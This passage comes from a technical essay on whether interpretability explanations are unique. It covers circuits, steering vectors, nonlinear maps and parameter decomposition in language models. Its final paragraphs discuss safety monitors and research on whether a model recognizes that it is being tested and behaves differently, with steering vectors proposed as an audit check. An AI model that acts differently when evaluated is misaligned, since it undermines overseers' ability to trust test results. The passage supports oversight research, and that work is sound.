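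Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in a second XOR network of the same size. Many readings are possible because the gate a neuron computes depends on which activations count as 1. One first-layer neuron has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when a single input is 1, and its lowest when both are 1. If activations above −0.003 count as 1, the neuron computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. If only activations above 0.321 count as 1, it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The circuit's other first-layer neuron follows the same pattern, so either neuron can be the NAND gate and the other the NOR gate.

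Some of the 24 readings differ much less than this. In one pair, a later neuron computes either "NAND or NOR" or just "NAND". The two differ only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which no input can produce. If we treat readings that give every neuron the same value on all four inputs as the same, only six remain. The totals in the table therefore probably overstate the variety, but even six is too many if the aim is to say what this circuit computes. An intervention could force NOR to 1 and NAND to 0, so a stricter test might separate some of the other readings too.

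Similarly, four of 56 formulas for XOR fitted this second network perfectly, in 12 locations altogether. One formula combines OR and NAND. Another uses the same neurons but labels their values NOR and AND, which only swaps 0 and 1 in both. The difference in location is harder to dismiss, because either of two neurons could hold the OR value and pass the test.

### Larger networks and different training

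Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of located algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had only one located algorithm.

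Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a much lower loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, without changing how many locations each had. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations, so the problem doesn't come from training alone.

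### When almost any algorithm fits

In these experiments, a variable of the algorithm had to be represented by particular neurons. Researchers who study language models usually allow it to be represented by a direction in activation space instead. They apply an invertible map φ to a layer's activations, replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when φ can be any invertible map.

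They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, provided that four other conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order.

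The second and third conditions explain why. If no two inputs share an activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation. It can then compute the algorithm's variables from that input and produce an activation that leads to the required output. A perfect IIA then shows what the map can compute but gives little information about the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, using Pythia models and an algorithm whose single inner variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect for the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, including before training began. The model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained model, which can't solve the task, so the problem extends beyond what they proved.

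Restricting φ to rotations and reflections makes the result depend on the network again. With these linear maps, the IIA roughly followed the model's progress during training and came close to perfect only at the end. In a smaller network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps fitted every layer. The linear search also has an advantage over a search for individual neurons, because it already covers every rotation and so rotating the residual stream doesn't change its best score.

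But Sutter and colleagues concede that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task itself. Allowing only linear maps also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues allowed no rotation and still found 159 locations.

Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When the training and test prompts used different names, the learned map failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will work on new prompts.

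### Different steering vectors, similar behaviour

Steering raises the same question about single directions. A researcher who finds a vector that makes a model more polite, for example, may conclude that the model uses that vector to represent politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the change in behaviour doesn't support this conclusion, because many other vectors would have had the same effect.

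Their argument uses a linear approximation. If h is the activation and α the steering strength, then for small α

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + α J v

where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to h. Any vector v₀ with J v₀ = 0 can be added to v without changing the right-hand side. Suppose the only output is the sum of two coordinates. The vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) then all raise it by 2, although the first two are at right angles. The approximation is exact for networks of rectifiers as long as no rectifier switches on or off. For other networks, the error grows with the square of α.

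GPT-2 has one exactly free direction, (1, 1, …, 1), because LayerNorm removes it. Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which doesn't remove this direction. J has far more rows than columns, since the vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has coordinates, and a matrix of this shape need not map any nonzero vector exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions in large models have almost no effect, but they estimate how many from the way activations vary, rather than from how the logits respond. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

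The case therefore depends heavily on the experiments, which used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, Venkatesh and Kurapath set v to the average difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to v and scored the models' output with classifiers. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 50 random vectors, d averaged more than 0.2 for three of the ten trait-model combinations, with a maximum of 0.291.

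This evidence is weaker than it looks. A random direction among thousands will barely overlap with the few that affect politeness, and adding a vector of length 1 isn't a demanding test if v is much longer.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted a vector by a different method, taking the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects on the text never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Similar effects could also mean that both were small, so the comparison is informative only where both vectors moved the trait well away from its unsteered level.

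A successful steering experiment therefore shows that v has an effect, which is enough for many practical purposes. But claiming that v is the model's own direction for politeness requires a reason to prefer it to the other vectors that work.

### Different circuits with a common core

Explanations that look different may still have a lot in common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". They sorted words into four bands by frequency and added a mixed sample as a fifth condition. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

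The circuits varied a great deal within bands as well as between them. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. Comparing bands had seemed to reveal specialized mechanisms, because their circuits contained different connections and were usually larger for rarer words. But the connections in a circuit, like the features of an SAE, depend partly on the run that produced them. Despite their different connections, the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's prompts.

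Bayat Makou and colleagues then kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. On the copying task, this core did essentially as well as a full circuit in every model except the smallest. On subject-verb agreement, it reached between 0.996 and 1.038 times the accuracy of the full circuits, averaged within each model, so it did slightly better than they did in some models.

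On subject-verb agreement, the core was almost as large as the average circuit, with 28 to 367 connections depending on the model, compared with 30 to 386. A stricter core, containing only the connections found in all five conditions, worked much worse. In the largest model, it had 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy on the copying task. So most of the variation is in connections that can substitute for one another, and a majority vote selects one set that works.

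To test whether the method can tell different mechanisms apart, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy from the prompt or give an answer it had memorized. In six models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 per cent of their connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21 per cent. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but it treats attention heads and MLP layers as units, so it could miss differences inside them.

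### Subspaces that recur across models

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for what separately trained models have in common. The method finds directions along which activations vary a lot and that strongly affect the output, then uses ablation to check that these directions are necessary and sufficient for the task.

Schiffman first trained three small transformers to predict a random process with four states. In each, a three-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional activations was necessary and sufficient. The three subspaces were almost at right angles to one another, but a linear change of coordinates matched their contents with an average correlation of about 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix A to describe how the state changes from one step to the next within each subspace. The eigenvalues of A closely matched those of the true process.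 Eigenvalues are useful to compare because changing coordinates turns A into M A M⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

The same approach gave a less tidy result for addition modulo 53. All three models learned to add by rotating, but they used different sets of the 26 possible rotations. A single rotation would have been enough. Whether the models learned the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

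Schiffman found a single direction that controls subject-verb agreement in each of six language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Reversing the activation along this direction made the models prefer the wrong verb form. Positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some correlation is expected, because the method selects directions that affect the choice of verb and all six models mostly choose the right one. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of whether the nouns were singular or plural.

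Indirect object identification required more than one direction. A subspace at the last token could reverse the answer, but removing it left most of the behaviour intact. Performance fell towards chance only when Schiffman also removed a subspace at the repeated name. The pairs of subspaces needed for the task had 16 to 143 dimensions in total. A matrix fitted to link the two subspaces in one model predicted, on average, 60 per cent of the response to a swap in another model, compared with 77 per cent for the second model's own matrix. The same description of what information the models use and roughly where it flows recurs across them, but the heads that carry the information could still differ.

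### When two explanations count as the same

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition that could settle such cases. Under this definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Checking every possible model is impossible, so they estimate equivalence from a sample, without having to specify the algorithm.

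Their procedure alters components outside a model's circuit for the task, which should give a variant with the same interpretation. It then tests whether the model's activations are closer, after allowing for linear changes of coordinates, to those of the variant or to those of a second model. If both models use the same algorithm, the variant and the second model should each be closer about half the time, and the score is 1. The score is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 0.5 if it is closer three quarters of the time.

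Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on transformers they had built by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their six algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. Pairs of models with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

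They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could lower the score even if both used the same algorithm. A task that both families are known to solve in the same way would be a useful control.

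The procedure also needs a starting circuit. If several circuits pass the usual tests, a component outside one may be inside another, so the choice of circuit could affect the variants and the score. Because the procedure compares activations up to a linear map, it may also classify models as different when they do the same thing in nonlinearly related coordinates. Lee and Kondor's result about equal outputs guarantees a linear map only at the final layer.

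### Does the problem carry over to large models?

XOR is an unusually easy test to pass. Two binary inputs allow only 16 functions, and a circuit has to get just four answers right. A circuit in a language model has to work on hundreds of prompts, which should rule out many more candidates. Large models also learn many tasks at once, and learning several tasks at once somewhat reduced the number of explanations in the small networks. But a large model has far more circuits to choose from, and the number of explanations in the small networks grew rapidly with size.

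Méloux and colleagues also studied a network with more realistic data, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that preserved those layers' output. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence from language models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, even though the circuits performed equally well. So circuits are not unique at that scale either. It is less clear whether their algorithms also differ, because circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation, and these appear to. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they cannot tell from their evidence whether the model contains several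 independent pathways or the search returns different parts of one redundant mechanism. Nobody can list every explanation of a model this large, so there is no count to compare directly with those for small networks.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. If an explanation is only meant to predict or control behaviour, several can be equally good, just as two steering vectors with the same effect are equally good. But explanations that agree on the tested inputs can disagree on others. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm fitted well for names used to train the map and badly for new ones.

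## What the cases share and how to make a claim robust

In all nine cases, something about the model stays fixed while the explanation changes. What stays fixed ranges from every output of the model to its score on a single test.

| What varies | Equivalent for every input? | What changed | What stayed the same | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where normalization scales and value biases sit | Yes, in its probabilities | Strongest connections between heads; zero ablation | Probabilities; mean ablation | 16 of the 60 strongest connections in common |
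| Scale of paired matrices inside a head | Yes | Ranking of heads by raw gradients | Attention weights; head outputs | Median overlap of the top three heads: 1/3 |
| Rotation or scale of the residual stream | Yes, with RMSNorm | Single coordinates; vector lengths | Logits; neuron activations | Kurtosis fell from far above 3 to about 3 |
| Frozen or recomputed final divisor | Same model, two calculations | Credit of each head | The logit | Average gap of 49 per cent of the removal effect |
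| Attention weights | On one text only | Credit of each token | The head's output | At least 63 free directions for 128 tokens |
| Units of a circuit | Learned features need an error term | Size and members of the circuit | The model's output | About 100-fold between output coordinates and neurons |
| Replacement for a removed component | No, a different intervention | Faithfulness; members of the circuit | The intact model | Faithfulness from below 0 to above 100 per cent |
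| Baseline for input features | No, a different comparison | Credit of each feature | Total credit, if the baselines give equal outputs | Credit of 1.5 to 6 out of 6 in a worked example |
| Explanation that passes a test | No, only an equal score | Circuit, reading or location | The test score | 45,702 explanations of one XOR network |

The figures in the last column have different units, so they don't rank the cases by seriousness.

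### Bookkeeping and changes of question

Folding, rescaling and rotation only change how the weights are written down, so a statement about the model's behaviour should stay the same after any of them. If the statement changes, the method that produced it has measured something about the notation.

Replacing a head's output with its average is a different experiment from replacing it with zero, and comparing an image with a white one measures a different contrast from comparing it with a black one. There is no reason to expect the two choices in either case to give the same number, and neither number is wrong. The same applies to freezing or recomputing the final divisor.

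Rival circuits and algorithms are harder to classify. Two of them may describe the same computation at different levels of detail, or they may contradict each other, in which case a better experiment could decide between them.

Rewriting a model in an equivalent form can also change what an experiment tests, without anyone noticing, if the experimenter doesn't update the instructions to match. For example, setting a head's output to zero has a different effect once the constant k_h has moved from the head to the layer's bias. To reproduce the raw model's zero ablation in the processed model, the experimenter has to set the head's output to −k_h, which cancels the constant in the bias. Similarly, if someone shifts the pixel values, a baseline of zeros represents a different image.

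### Testing a claim about one head

The claim that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small produces the name in the indirect-object task ("Mary", in the usual example) could mean that the head's output favours "Mary", that the model would fail without the head, or that the head copies the name from earlier in the sentence. Researchers have to decide which they mean before testing the claim.

A testable version would be that, at the last token, head 9.9 raises the logit of the name that appears once relative to that of the name that appears twice, compared with the head's average output on prompts with three unrelated names, and that it does so by copying a name it attends to. This version specifies the unit, the output measure, the position and the reference value.

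The next step is to list the ways the weights can change without changing the model's output probabilities. In GPT-2, these include mixing the coordinates inside a head's query-key and value-output pairs, moving normalization scales and value biases, rotating the residual stream around the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and adding a constant to every logit. The heads in a layer can also be reordered, so a label such as "9.9" has to follow its head to the new position. But none of the rewrites that Wang and Wang catalogued blends two heads, because each head has its own softmax. The architecture therefore makes each head a distinct unit, although a computation could still be spread over several heads.

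Then rewrite the model and rerun the method. Kim gives a checklist for gradient-based scores, most of which applies to other methods too:

- Prove on paper that the rewrite is exact, because an approximate one would confound every later comparison.
- Apply it at several strengths. For rescaling, Kim suggests ranges of 0.5 to 2, 0.25 to 4 and 0.125 to 10.
- Compare the model's outputs before comparing explanations, and discard any run in which they differ by more than rounding error.
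- Report changes in the score separately from changes in the decision based on it, since either can change without the other.
- Repeat the test with a control that the rewrite can't affect.

For head 9.9, one could multiply W_V and its bias by a random invertible matrix and W_O by the inverse, and separately switch between raw and processed weights. Centring the unembedding shifts the logits, so the check should compare probabilities. The attention weights and the effect of mean ablation should stay the same. The head's direct credit for "Mary" over "John" can shift between raw and processed weights, because k_h moves out of the head. These shifts nearly cancel in the average over prompts if every name is the right answer as often as the wrong one, and only differences in the divisor σ keep them from cancelling completely.

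Where possible, the evidence should use quantities that no equivalent rewrite of the head's weights can change. For copying, that quantity is the product W_O W_V, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues' copying test of the name movers already depends only on it. For where the head attends, the evidence can use the attention weights or the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The length of the head's key vectors and the size of its weight gradients are not reliable evidence, because such a rewrite can change them.

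Some conventions are unavoidable, and researchers should choose them by a stated rule before seeing the results. Splitting the logit among heads, for example, requires deciding how to treat the divisor and k_h. For this claim, it makes sense to leave out k_h, because a constant doesn't depend on which name appears once. One can freeze the divisor and also report the effect when it is recomputed. Kim similarly allows a score that changes only under strong rescaling, as long as an explicit convention fixes the coordinates and is reported wherever the score is.

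Testing the claim also requires more than one reference value. Besides the average over three-name prompts, one could use the head's output on a matched prompt with other names and the constant that harms performance least. The reference prompts should replace all the original names, because Zhang and Nanda missed most name movers when they corrupted only the repeated one. Removing several heads together is also a useful test. Ablating all three main name movers lowered the lead only slightly, which gives little support to the claim that the model needs head 9.9.

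The last step is to find a prediction on which the rival explanations disagree. One rival explanation is that head 9.9 writes a nearly fixed vector that happens to favour certain names, like the head in GELU-4L that always wrote towards "bottom". Replacing the value vector at "Mary" with one for "Alice" distinguishes the two explanations, because the head's output should hardly change if it writes a fixed vector.

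Another rival explanation is that several heads share the copying. Making the same replacement first in head 9.9 alone and then in all the name movers at once would show how much each replacement can change the answer. A replacement may also trigger less self-repair than an ablation does, because the later heads still receive a name.

The existing evidence supports the narrower claim that head 9.9 attends to the name that appears once and raises its logit. Other heads can perform much of the same function, so the original claim that head 9.9 "produces" the name overstates its role.

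### A basis chosen by its effect on the next layer

Some researchers have looked for a principle that would pick out one decomposition, so that they could state fewer conventions. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) look for directions in each layer that affect the next layer and interact with as few of its directions as possible.

The method first centres a layer's activations, rotates them to the directions of greatest variance, and rescales every direction to a variance of one. It then computes the derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to these coordinates, stacks the results for all inputs into one matrix J, and rotates again to the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. It drops directions with eigenvalues near zero, because these barely affect the next layer, and scales the others by the size of their effect. The procedure starts at the last layer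 and works backwards.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, a with a variance of 1 and b with a variance of 100, and the next layer uses only a, with a weight of 1. Ranking directions by variance puts b first. The local interaction basis drops b and keeps a.

Multiplying a by ten and dividing its reading weight by ten doesn't change this. Rescaling a to a variance of one undoes the multiplication, and the derivative is 0.1 × 10 = 1, as before. More generally, any invertible mixing of an earlier layer's coordinates changes the rescaled activations only by a rotation. The eigenvectors rotate with them, so the final coordinates stay the same up to their signs, provided that no two eigenvalues are equal. The method therefore removes the effect of an arbitrary choice of coordinates in these layers. In the last layer, which it doesn't rescale to equal variances, it removes only the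 effect of rotations.

The basis worked well on a small image classifier. Keeping only 25 connections between each pair of layers preserved the classifier's accuracy. A single direction in the final layer distinguished animals from vehicles almost as well as the classifier's own output (ROC-AUC of 0.932 versus 0.946).

In GPT-2 small, four directions tracked the position of a token, but a random sample of the others was hard to interpret. The connections were only slightly sparser than with the directions of greatest variance. This may be because the method can't find more directions than the layer has coordinates, so it can't separate features in superposition. Its results also depend on the dataset, which layers are included, and the choice to measure effects on the next layer instead of the final one.

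### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for a model's parts in its weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there, and that methods based on activations have not yet produced a canonical way to factor a model. An early version needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the approach more practical, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter form, called VPD, to a whole language model.

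VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads the input along v_c and writes along u_c. For every token, an auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The model then has to work with altered weights

W' = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, for any m_c between g_c and 1

A piece with g_c = 1 stays whole, while one with g_c = 0 can be removed fully, partly or not at all, in any combination with the others. The remainder Δ can also be removed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training samples some at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. Further terms in the objective keep the importances low, penalize pieces needed on many tokens, and keep Δ small.

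VPD allows any combination of pieces to be removed, which discourages artificial pieces that cancel. Suppose someone writes a weight of 2 as 2 + 5 − 5. Removing 5 and −5 together does no harm, so a method that tests only joint removal could call both unimportant. But removing −5 alone changes the weight to 7, so VPD would have to count both as important. It therefore favours a decomposition without them.

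Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. When they kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. They also found a weakness when they searched for damaging combinations. The KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps.

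Transcoders, which are related to SAEs, imitate an MLP layer using learned features. In a comparison with VPD, the number of features in a transcoder grew with the size of its dictionary, while VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main experiment. So dictionary size, a convention that affects every count of SAE features, seems to matter much less for VPD.

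The results also bear on claims about single heads, because in this model a computation was spread across several heads even though the architecture keeps them separate. Most query and key pieces in the attention layer studied had weight in every head. One head in that layer looked like a typical previous-token head, which attends mainly to the token just before the current one. But the same pair of query and key pieces produced attention to recent tokens in several heads, and removing its contribution greatly reduced that attention in all of them.

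### What parameter decomposition leaves open

VPD gives different pieces when run with different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the writing directions, 0.52 for the reading directions and 0.28 for whole pieces. The figure for whole pieces is lower largely because the cosine between two pieces is the product of the cosines of their two directions. Untrained pieces scored 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent than VPD, averaging 0.61 and 0.81 for their two types.

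They doubt that this counts heavily against VPD. They think a network may have a space of equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether the pieces reflect the network's computation than about whether the same pieces recur. That priority is reasonable, but it means giving up the hope that the principle would single out one decomposition.

Mixing the coordinates inside a query-key pair, one of the earlier rewrites, transforms the u_c of each VPD piece but leaves the altered model's outputs the same for every choice of m_c. The main terms of VPD's objective therefore don't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the penalty on the size of Δ and the cosine similarities between runs do. Reversing the signs of both u_c and v_c leaves a piece unchanged, so the sign of its activation is arbitrary, as it is for a gated neuron.

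There is again a larger ambiguity for pieces that are needed on every token. If two pieces of a matrix always have an importance of 1, only their sum matters, so one can remix them like the coordinates of a low-rank adapter. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly expects the method to have trouble separating circuits that are all active on every token.

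Bushnaq and colleagues say that working on parameters avoids choosing a baseline for activations. But VPD removes a piece by scaling it towards zero, so zero is its baseline in weight space. VPD also requires a decision about how much damage from the worst combinations is acceptable. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled answer, and point out that demanding complete robustness could exclude decompositions that most people would consider valid.

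The stricter test could still be useful for ordinary circuits. The Alignment Forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for identifying which pieces mattered to an output. A researcher could test the indirect-object circuit similarly, by searching for the set of heads outside it whose removal does the most damage, instead of removing all the outside heads together.

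### Tying weights to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September, start from the observation that the weights alone allow many decompositions. Their method, ASPD, adds a constraint from the activations. It learns a sparse list of features, as an SAE does, and uses each feature as a switch for one piece of a weight matrix. If x is the input to the matrix and s_c is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, the reconstructed output is

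ŷ = Σ_c s_c (v_c · x) u_c

Training reduces both the error in ŷ and the error in reconstructing the activations from the same features. The training signal comes from the matrix's own output, so it doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four examples that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give a score of 0.20.

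| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

They also removed the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature of a separately trained SAE. In Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For VPD the figure was 0.9, no better than random. The comparison may not show VPD at its best, because Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed all the matrices of a small model together.

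Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the indirect-object circuit. In head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, they found a query piece and a key piece whose removal strongly suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Pieces of the head's output feed into the queries of the name movers. The training used no information about the circuit, so the match with known head roles is encouraging. But some pieces were less specific than the expected computation. One responded to any token after a name, not just the token after "John".

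ASPD is easier to use on large models partly because it doesn't require unimportant pieces to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped this requirement after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. Without it, pieces that cancel each other are harder to rule out. The method also requires choosing a dictionary size, a level of sparsity and a place to read the activations.

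The squared error in ŷ also depends on how scale is divided between paired weight matrices, which is a matter of convention. Multiplying one head's value matrix by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten leaves the model unchanged. But the head's values become ten times larger, so the same relative error in them adds a hundred times as much to the squared error, and training could find different pieces. Balancing the scales of each pair before the decomposition would remove this dependence.

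### When invariance is not enough

A score that passes the rewriting test must also predict something, such as the damage from removing a head or the model's behaviour on new prompts. Giving every head a score of zero is invariant but gives no information about the heads. The local interaction basis is a less extreme example, since it removes the dependence on coordinates but explains little about GPT-2.

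Another objection is that training makes some coordinates meaningful. The nonlinear function gives neurons special axes, and Adam puts large values along the axes of the residual stream. Coordinates can also affect what a model learns next. When Kim rescaled a value-output pair and transferred Adam's running averages correctly, the next step still changed the product of the two matrices differently. The change had a cosine similarity of 0.676 to the change without rescaling.

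The rewriting test remains useful, but a result that fails it by changing under rotation may still be true of one set of weights. Someone auditing a single released model can use its coordinates as they are if the deployed copy has the same weights. Quantization software may have rotated or rescaled the deployed copy's weights.

Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, an account of an attention layer in terms of heads and one in terms of pieces that span heads can both add up to the same weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. Accepting several accounts is harmless when they answer different questions or when one can translate between them. But if two accounts predict different results for the same intervention, as "only head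 9.9 copies the name" and "three heads share the copying" do, at least one of them is wrong.

### Does a working tool need a unique explanation?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and using more complex methods only when these fail. On this view, a monitor that flags harmful requests needs a low error rate, and it doesn't matter if many other directions in the model would have worked equally well.

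Not everyone accepts this as a guide for research. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post argues that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* says that the pragmatic and ambitious camps are each right about something important and each miss something.

For a monitor, the pragmatic argument is convincing as long as the test data resemble the data the monitor will be used on. Two monitors that read different directions can agree on every test example and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so test scores can't be used to choose between them. Running both and examining their disagreements is a safeguard that takes little effort and doesn't require deciding which direction the model itself uses.

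An audit can require more evidence. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* begins with Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes that it is being evaluated. Suppose an auditor adds a steering vector that stops a model from mentioning tests, and the model still behaves well. This is reassuring only if the vector also removed whatever makes the model act differently when tested. Another vector might stop the same remarks without affecting that mechanism, or affect the mechanism without stopping the remarks. The auditor should check whether the good behaviour continues under several vectors that stop these remarks equally well, but doesn't need to find the one true direction for "this is a test".
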